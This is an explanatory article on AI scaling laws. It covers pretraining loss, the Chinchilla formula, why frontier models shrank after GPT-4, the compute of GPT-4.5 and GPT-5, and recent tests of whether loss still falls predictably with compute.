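# Scaling laws and model size in frontier AI since 2025

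## What are scaling laws, and what makes a model larger?

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how well an AI model will perform from its size, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used in training. Researchers fit the formula to many small training runs and extrapolate to a large one, which is usually too expensive to attempt more than once. The best-known scaling laws concern large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and from 2020 they gave developers a reason to build larger ones. Between 2023 and 2025 the leading models mostly stopped growing, and progress came largely from later stages of training and from letting models reason for longer before they answered. Since late 2025 developers have again attributed large gains to larger models and better early training. Some observers have concluded that scaling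 is back, though whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by "scaling".

### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text in which 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Given some text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

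The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares training to fitting a curve through points on a graph. A straight line has two adjustable numbers and a cubic curve has four. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token throughout a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made those predictions better. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this simple process produces.

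Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Raschka (2026) argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that, roughly, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

Running the finished model also takes computation, known as inference compute. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and each token of those steps takes as much computation as a token of the answer. If it writes 20,000 tokens of working before a 500-token reply, it uses about 41 times as much computation as it would for the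 reply alone. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attributed particularly large recent gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to this use of extra computation, and added that developers were continuing to train larger models.

### Pretraining loss

The quantity that most scaling laws predict is pretraining loss, the average error of a base model in predicting text. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that each word is one token and that a model gives the words these probabilities (the figures are invented):

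| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 2.84. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. If a better model doubled the probability of "chocolate" to 0.04 and kept the other probabilities the same, its loss would be 2.61.

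OpenAI calls the same quantity log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 17, which means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 17 equally likely tokens.

Researchers measure loss on held-out text, which is text excluded from the training data, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising. The loss depends on which text they choose and how they split it into tokens. For example, OpenAI measures its base models on code from its own codebase, so its figures are not meaningfully comparable with a loss on web pages.

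### The formula

The standard form of the law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

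E is the loss floor, the loss that even an ideal predictor would have because a sentence can continue in more than one sensible way. A loss of 1.69 is about the uncertainty of a choice among five or six equally likely tokens. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, however good the training, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of data.

Both of these terms shrink slowly as the model and its data grow. Halving the parameter term takes nearly 8 times the parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times the data. Increasing only one quantity shrinks only its own term, so if a developer keeps adding parameters while D stays fixed, A/N^α approaches zero but B/D^β stays the same.

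The formula has no term for computation, but N and D between them fix it. Kaplan and colleagues worked out the usual rule. Passing a token forward through the model takes about 2 operations per parameter. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many. That makes 6 per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" matters only for a design called mixture of experts, described below. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every parameter is active. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule is an approximation. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in six of their models more carefully, their totals were within 10 per cent of the rule's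 estimates.

### Larger models or more data?

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss. They concluded that developers should train very large models on relatively modest amounts of text and stop long before the loss levels off. They estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 80 per cent more text.

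Developers followed the advice and trained GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) on about 300 billion tokens each. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, was trained on slightly fewer.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind re-estimated the best split between parameters and data and got a different answer. They used three methods: tracking the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute, varying model size within nine fixed compute budgets, and fitting the formula above. These gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and data should grow about equally, each by roughly a factor of three when the compute budget grows tenfold.

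Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the training schedule. Training algorithms change a model's parameters in large steps at first and smaller ones towards the end, and the loss improves as the steps shrink. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, so a loss measured partway through a run was worse than the same model would have reached on a schedule that ended there. The error was greatest for short runs, which belong to small compute budgets. It made the best model size at those budgets look too small, so the best size appeared to grow faster with compute than it does. Many of the models in the 2020 study also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend bends somewhat at larger sizes.

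As a test, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as much data and, by their count, with the same compute. The predicted losses below come from putting each model's parameter count and amount of training data into the formula.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
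| Parameter term, A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term, B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lowered its loss by 0.03, but its smaller amount of training data raised it by 0.09. Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.06 lower overall, but it did clearly better on most of the tests. On MMLU, it scored higher in 51 of the 57 subjects and lower in 4. Chinchilla also had a slightly better optimiser and a slightly different mix of text, which may have affected the comparison, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at that scale. Still, the result showed that a model with more parameters is not necessarily better.

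Chinchilla's popular rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, is less certain than it sounds. For a trillion-parameter model, one of the paper's three methods gives 21 trillion tokens as the right amount of data and another gives 94 trillion. Later studies disagree about the ratio too, and *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) points out that the form of the equation, the training setup and the optimiser can all change the answer.

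The Chinchilla ratio is also meant only to get the lowest loss from a given training budget. A developer who expects heavy use has a reason to train a smaller model on many more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model needs less compute for every token it later reads or writes. The 100-billion-parameter example above gets 300 tokens per parameter, fifteen times the Chinchilla ratio.

### Size in a mixture of experts

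So far "size" has meant one number, but a mixture-of-experts model has two sizes. Some of its layers contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The total parameter count includes every parameter in the model, while the active parameter count includes only those that a given token passes through.

A model with 1 trillion total parameters and 50 billion active parameters, trained on the same 30 trillion tokens, would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, half the compute of the dense 100-billion-parameter model. It would be ten times larger than the dense model measured by memory, since the machines that run it must hold every expert, but half the size measured by arithmetic per token.

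Parameter counts were already ambiguous in 2021, when Google's Switch Transformer had 1.7 trillion total parameters, six times as many as Gopher. Its mixture-of-experts design made that possible by keeping computation per token low. Adding experts does improve a model, but a trillion parameters in a mixture of experts improve it less than a trillion in a dense model. The formula above does not settle how much less, because it has a single N and Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to dense models. A headline parameter count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers all the parameters or only those active for each token.

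### Measuring capability

People use models to do tasks, but loss measures only how well they predict. Individual benchmarks such as MMLU test tasks, but good models eventually score near the top, and the scores then no longer distinguish between them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI, addresses this by combining results from 41 benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, from whatever results overlap. A model earns a higher ECI by doing well on harder benchmarks.

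The index's units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150, and there is no maximum. Epoch AI estimates that the best available score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a ten-point lead equals about nine months of progress at that pace. Because the index combines benchmark results, a model tuned to popular benchmarks will score too high, and a specialised model may score unfairly low. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI.

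### Four meanings of "scaling is back"

In its most literal sense, the phrase can mean that new models have more parameters. This is a claim about design, and it can be true without any rise in spending or quality, as Gopher and the Switch Transformer both show. Anyone making this claim needs to specify whether they mean total or active parameters.

It can also mean that developers are using more compute for pretraining, which they can do by adding data without enlarging the model. A more capable model is not necessarily evidence of record compute use. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate how much compute its models take to train. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and often far less. The figure appears in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*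 (2026), a Chinese news report. It is only an upper limit, more than 170 times Gopher's training compute, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's training runs grew from one year to the next.

A third possibility is that pretraining loss is falling faster, and there is direct evidence for this. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 base models and found that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. But better data and algorithms also lower loss, with no extra compute. Researchers often fold these gains into a single figure called effective compute. If improved methods let a run of 10^25 FLOP reach a loss that once took 4 × 10^25, its effective compute is 4 × 10^25. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka remarked that he would love to see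 it plotted against training compute instead. Without that, the fall in loss shows that pretraining improved, but doesn't establish that its scale increased.

The strongest claim is that larger size, more pretraining compute or lower loss has *caused* models to become more capable. Higher scores alone cannot establish this, since post-training and longer reasoning also raise them. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Epoch AI's trend also suggests that scores rise for reasons other than scale, with the frontier gaining 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared and non-reasoning models gaining 6. This comparison is not controlled, because the base models underneath the reasoning models were changing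 too. A proper test would take base models that differ only in scale, give them identical post-training and the same amount of inference compute, and measure the difference in their capabilities.

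## Why did frontier models stop growing after GPT-4?

Frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, grew quickly until 2023. OpenAI's first GPT had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, two years later, had 175 billion. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated for Epoch AI that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had about 1.8 trillion. If that trend had continued, the leading models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Instead, Erdil estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

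### Estimating size from price and speed

OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose these sizes, so Erdil inferred them from how fast the models generated text and what they cost, since larger models are slower and more expensive to run.

| Model | Tokens per second | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100–150 | $10 |
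| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

Erdil then used an Epoch AI model of serving costs to work out how quickly and cheaply Nvidia's H200 chips could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. To run comfortably at more than 100 tokens per second, GPT-4o had to be much smaller than GPT-4, probably about an eighth of the size. Erdil warned that the resulting estimate of 200 billion parameters could easily be off by a factor of two.

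The estimate for Claude is less certain. With a very well optimised system, Anthropic might have broken even at that price and speed on a model as large as GPT-4. Erdil reached the lower figure by assuming that Anthropic charged well above cost.

Open-weight models, whose sizes are public, are further evidence that models improved after GPT-4 without getting larger. Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on an index of many benchmarks. Both are dense, though, and GPT-4 was probably a mixture of experts, so the difference in active parameters was smaller than the difference in total parameters.

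### Why smaller models made sense

After the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, developers had far more users than they had planned for, and the cost of running a model began to rival the cost of training it. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running, so running a model uses more compute in total than training it did once the model has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

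This makes it worthwhile to train a smaller model for longer. By the Chinchilla formula, a dense model with an eighth of Chinchilla's parameters could match its predicted loss if trained on about 20 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training would take 1.8 times the compute, but each token served would take an eighth as much, so the smaller model would use less compute overall after serving about 4 trillion tokens. This extrapolates the formula well beyond the training runs used to fit it, but developers did make trades of this kind. Erdil's example is Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took more training compute than Llama 2 70B but had no more parameters. Limited server memory at the time was another reason to keep models small.

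The Chinchilla result had pushed developers towards smaller models and more data even before they considered serving costs. Erdil regarded this shift as a one-time correction.

Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, let small models perform better than their size would suggest. Erdil thought GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably both been distilled from larger models. If so, the models on sale had shrunk more than the largest models inside the labs. Developers could also use compute to generate better training text, which raised the cost of training without making the model larger.

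Reasoning models gave developers another reason not to make models larger. If a model writes ten reasoning tokens for every token the user sees, the speed and cost of each token matter much more.

Reinforcement learning also took very little compute at first for what it achieved. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), until about September 2024 most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Tripling post-training therefore raised the total by only about 2 per cent, while tripling pretraining nearly tripled it. With the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that these techniques could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining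 and $2 million of post-training performs as well as one with $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

### The reports of a "wall"

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that the largest new training runs had disappointed their developers. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes a report by The Information on an OpenAI model code-named Orion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May that Orion would probably be significantly better than the previous flagship. Employees who had used Orion said it improved on the previous flagship far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might not be better at coding.

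Bloomberg had similar accounts from all three leading American developers, in a report that NDTV republished. OpenAI's Orion had done poorly on unfamiliar coding questions, partly for lack of coding data. Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus, which it never released, and found it better than its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost warranted.

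The published reports relied on anonymous sources and gave no figures for loss. They show that the models fell short of what people at the companies had hoped for, but not whether the models fell short of a scaling law. Some of the trouble was practical. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) described hardware failures, power shortages and runs whose results researchers might not know for months.

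Hu and Tong also quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and early champion of scaling who had left to start his own company. He told them that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Altman responded to the reports by posting "There is no wall". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, called the laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing, though he wasn't certain. Altman and Amodei both had a commercial interest in scaling continuing to work.

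In December, Sutskever told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", as reported in Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. He argued that compute keeps growing but data (D in the Chinchilla formula) does not, because there is only one internet, and he compared its text to a fossil fuel. He also said that existing data could still take AI further, according to a news report reposted by Low (2024). His forecast left open how much a larger model could still gain before the data runs out.

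### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) reported. It was OpenAI's largest model and answered without reasoning first. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presented it as an advance in pretraining, with broader knowledge and a better grasp of what users wanted.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. According to OpenAI's chief system architect, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, no single cluster available to the company was large enough, so it trained the model across several. Leaked figures cited by the AI news site Transformer suggest that GPT-4 used about 25,000 older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If an H100 does the work of three A100s, GPT-4.5 had very roughly 5 to 20 times GPT-4's training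 compute. Each earlier GPT generation had brought an increase of about 100 times, so employees who compared GPT-4.5 with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were expecting more than its compute justified.

Members of the GPT-4.5 team later described data as a tighter limit than compute. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* quotes them as saying they were "no longer compute constrained" on their best models, and that future gains would come from using data more efficiently.

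The launch announcement compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
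| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance software jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all five tests. It also correctly answered 62.5 per cent of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, against 38.2 per cent for GPT-4o. But o3-mini scored far higher than GPT-4.5 in mathematics, and clearly higher in science and on SWE-bench, one of the two coding tests. (A later OpenAI table lowers o3-mini's SWE-bench score to 49.3 per cent, still well above GPT-4.5's.) Coding was very important commercially. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

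GPT-4.5 was also expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists the model at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, and the output price was 15 times GPT-4o's. Quartz reported that Altman called the model "giant" and "expensive" and said OpenAI could not offer it to all paying users at once because the company was "out of GPUs". Even at launch, OpenAI was unsure whether it would keep serving the model to developers.

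In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that developers would lose access to GPT-4.5 on 14 July. It was withdrawing the model, it said, because the new GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many key capabilities, at much lower cost and with less delay. GPT-4.1's output price was $8, about a nineteenth of GPT-4.5's. It scored 54.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, although GPT-4.5 was still slightly ahead on GPQA and on OpenAI's hardest test of following instructions. According to Techzine, a spokesperson added that OpenAI wanted to prioritise developing future models. Paying ChatGPT users kept GPT-4.5 until late June 2026, when OpenAI retired it as one of several older models with limited usage, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

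### GPT-5 and its training compute

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI concluded that its final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which would make GPT-5 the first GPT to use less than its immediate predecessor. Epoch AI said this was because OpenAI had found a way to improve models with less compute and had little time.

OpenAI could have applied the new RL methods to GPT-4.5. But these methods require a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and high-quality training tasks, which take time to create. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding, and some people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

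Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all the gains in its models came from post-training. If they are right, GPT-5 was about an eighth of the size of GPT-4 by Erdil's estimate. In December 2024, Erdil had predicted with 80 per cent confidence that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

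A smaller final training run did not mean that OpenAI was using less compute overall. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, much of it for experiments. It is also unclear whether GPT-5's training compute should include the compute used to train any larger model that wrote some of its training data.

### Had larger models stopped paying?

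One interpretation of this period is that larger models were no longer worth the money. The main evidence is GPT-4.5, though xAI's Grok 4 also supports this view. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers blamed weaker algorithms, so Grok 4's results don't isolate the effect of scale.

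The other reading is that RL offered a better return for a while, when developers lacked the chips to scale up everything at once. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. If GPT-5 had followed the old trend, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, which by You's estimate would have taken at least 200,000 chips and probably more. Scaling up directly from GPT-4's run gives a higher figure, about 800,000 H100s for a hundredfold increase. OpenAI would have had to commit something like half its chips for three months, while it also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

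The second reading fits the evidence better. GPT-4.5 did improve on GPT-4o, in some areas by a lot. The small reasoning models that beat it had a kind of training that it lacked, so their success is little evidence of what the same training would have done for a larger model. Kourabi and Patel also write that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from scaling up pretraining, and that OpenAI had pretraining problems of its own, which it has since fixed. Some of what looked like a general limit may therefore have been specific to OpenAI. Bengio and colleagues likewise found that more compute for initial training was still improving models, even as more of the gains came from later stages. The first reading does hold in a commercial sense, since few customers in 2025 had a reason to pay GPT-4.5's price.

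The advantage of RL was also bound to shrink as developers spent more on it. Epoch AI cited an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to equal it in eight months, and tripling it would then double total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to start growing again, and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5, if developers could find enough good data and RL tasks. New data centres would supply the chips, though You did not expect a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

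## Do scaling laws still hold, and how much is a further gain worth?

Outsiders could not test the 2024 reports that scaling had hit a wall against a scaling law, but Microsoft has since published enough about one large model, MAI-Base-2, to allow such a test. The model's loss came very close to the curve fitted to a series of smaller models. On that curve, a further tenfold increase in compute now lowers the loss only slightly, and people who accept the curve disagree about whether the gain is worth the money.

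### The test on MAI-Base-2

MAI-Base-2 is a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion total parameters and 80 billion active ones. Microsoft pretrained it on 50 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual rule. The run lasted 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*.

Microsoft also trained a "ladder" of five smaller models with 18 to 42 layers, compared with 102 in MAI-Base-2. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the smaller models had 0.7 to 7 billion active parameters. Microsoft trained every model, including the largest, on 625 tokens per active parameter and repeated the data to the same extent for each. Training compute therefore ranged from about 1.8 × 10^21 to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP per model across the ladder.

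Because the ratio of tokens to parameters never changes, the amount of compute fixes both, and the two shrinking terms in the Chinchilla formula can merge into one. The law that Microsoft AI (2026) published is:

L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C / 10^22)^−0.177

C is training compute in FLOP and 0.696 is the loss floor. The floor applies to Microsoft's own weighted mix of test text, so it cannot be compared with Chinchilla's 1.69.

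A law of this kind predicts only the loss at the end of training. Bu and colleagues at Meta wanted to predict the loss throughout the run. They found that in a well-built series of models of increasing size, the loss curves almost coincide when progress is plotted as a fraction of the run and each model's loss is rescaled to finish at 1. A forecaster can then take the curve's shape from the small models and its final level from the scaling law.

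The forecast for MAI-Base-2 used Microsoft's scaling law to set the final level of the loss. The shape of the loss curve came from a fit to the ladder of smaller runs and the first 3 of the large run's 95 checkpoints (saved copies of the model), all from before 23 per cent of training. The forecast extended over about 130 times more compute. Its error on the other 92 checkpoints averaged 0.34 per cent and was at most 0.68 per cent, and its prediction of the final loss was within 0.3 per cent.

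An error of 0.3 per cent is larger than it sounds, because at this scale the loss falls very slowly as compute increases. Under Microsoft's scaling law, lowering the final loss by 0.3 per cent would take about 13 per cent more compute.

Bu and colleagues also made this prediction after the run had finished, using a little information from the run itself. If Microsoft used MAI-Base-2's own final loss when fitting its law, the close match at the end is partly a result of that fit. Bu and colleagues' experiment on their own models is cleaner, though much smaller. From models of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5 per cent throughout training. Together, the two results are good evidence that loss still falls predictably, at least when the large model follows the same recipe as the small ones.

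### What a tenfold increase buys

The table applies Microsoft's scaling law at five levels of compute. The last is about four times the compute used for MAI-Base-2, so no published run in the family has tested the law at that level.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Predicted loss | Gain from the last tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.428 | 1.124 | |
| 10^23 | 0.285 | 0.981 | 0.143 |
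| 10^24 | 0.189 | 0.885 | 0.095 |
| 10^25 | 0.126 | 0.822 | 0.063 |
| 10^26 | 0.084 | 0.780 | 0.042 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss remaining above the floor, so halving that remainder takes about 50 times the compute. The absolute gain shrinks with each tenfold increase. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.042, compared with 0.143 for going from 10^22 to 10^23, and uses a thousand times as much extra compute. The reduction in loss per additional FLOP is therefore about 3,400 times smaller.

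A tenfold increase does not always remove one-third of the loss above the floor. The Chinchilla formula gives a reduction of about 30 per cent. One set of Bu and colleagues' own models had an exponent of only 0.091, which gives a reduction of 19 per cent.

The start-up Magic published a shorter series in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It measures loss in bits per byte, so models that split text into tokens differently can be compared. On private code, training runs at roughly 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP reached losses of 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194. The last increase in compute lowered loss by 0.008, less than half the 0.020 reduction from the previous increase. On mathematical reasoning, the last reduction was about half the previous one.

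Under a scaling law like Microsoft's, each gain should be about two-thirds of the one before, so Magic's last gain is somewhat smaller than expected. Four points are too few to tell whether the curve is really bending or the largest run was less well tuned.

### A law belongs to a recipe

Magic published its series mainly to advertise a better recipe. It reports matching the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, on private code with 1/48 of the compute. Both developers could have accurate scaling laws and still get very different losses from the same amount of compute.

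Most improvements of this sort move the whole curve without changing its steepness. For instance, a better optimiser might save 40 per cent of the compute at every scale. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report changes that also alter the steepness. In their most successful design, the model gains layers partway through training. They reason that networks learn simple patterns first, so extra depth is more useful later in the run.

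To reach the same loss as the growing model, a standard model needed 1.55 times as much compute at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. In a fair test of the fitted curve, a 7.4-billion-parameter model trained with eight times the largest compute in the fit matched the prediction. Chen and colleagues also project an advantage of 2.7 times at 10^25 FLOP, but that is more than 8,000 times the compute of their largest run, and techniques that help small models often stop helping large ones.

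If results like theirs hold up, "a third per tenfold" describes how Microsoft built models in 2026 and doesn't limit what a tenfold increase can achieve.

### How fits go wrong

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) includes a toy simulation in its discussion of why scaling laws are hard to fit. The basic difficulty is that the small models lie on one part of the curve and the large model on another.

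Two quite different formulas can make similar predictions where there is data but diverge at larger scales. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 law, for example, sets no minimum loss, whereas the Chinchilla law does. By the equations in a forum post, *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, the Kaplan law predicts a loss of 2.10 at 10^22 FLOP and the Chinchilla law predicts 2.14, which would be hard to tell apart in practice. At 10^26 FLOP, they predict 1.32 and 1.80.

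Choosing the right formula does not remove the problem. Suppose a ladder has only three models, at 1.8 × 10^21, 1.8 × 10^22 and 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and Microsoft's law describes them perfectly. A developer measures two of the losses correctly but gets the third 1 per cent too high, then fits a curve of the same form through the three points and uses it to forecast a run the size of MAI-Base-2. (The mistakes are invented.)

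| Loss measured 1% too high | Fitted floor | Forecast loss | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.696 | 0.804 | 0 |
| Smallest model | 0.738 | 0.817 | +1.6% |
| Middle model | 0.501 | 0.756 | −6.0% |
| Largest model | 0.770 | 0.839 | +4.3% |

The mistake in the middle model is the most damaging. It makes the curve seem to flatten less than it does, which lowers the fitted floor and makes the forecast too optimistic. When the real run came in at 0.804, its developers might well conclude that scaling had stopped working, although the only error was in measuring a small model. The fitted floor also varies far more than the forecast, which is a reason to distrust confident statements about how close today's models are to the limit.

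A real ladder has more models, which average out some of the error, but a 1 per cent error is still easy to make. Before each run, a developer chooses hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, such as how far each update moves the parameters. Bad settings raise the loss, and the scaling law only describes models trained with good ones.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how much scaling laws depend on the number of settings tried. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size and kept the best, no law was visible. With 16, they still could not fit one reliably. With 64, the law appeared but extrapolated poorly. It was accurate only with 256.

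Small models are the most sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A researcher who tries four combinations at random therefore has about a 28 per cent chance of getting that close with the small model and about a 73 per cent chance with the large one. Such limited tuning makes small models look worse than they are by a wider margin than large ones, which gives the fitted curve the wrong shape.

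This may partly explain why Li and colleagues found many published laws hard to reproduce, and those built on models of 100 million parameters or less unreliable. Lourie and colleagues argue that the laws do exist at that size and that researchers had tuned their models too little to see them. How parameters were counted mattered less, as different methods all gave reasonable laws. But shrinking the update steps towards the end of training cut the error on the test models by 98 per cent, which fits Hoffmann and colleagues' diagnosis of the 2020 law.

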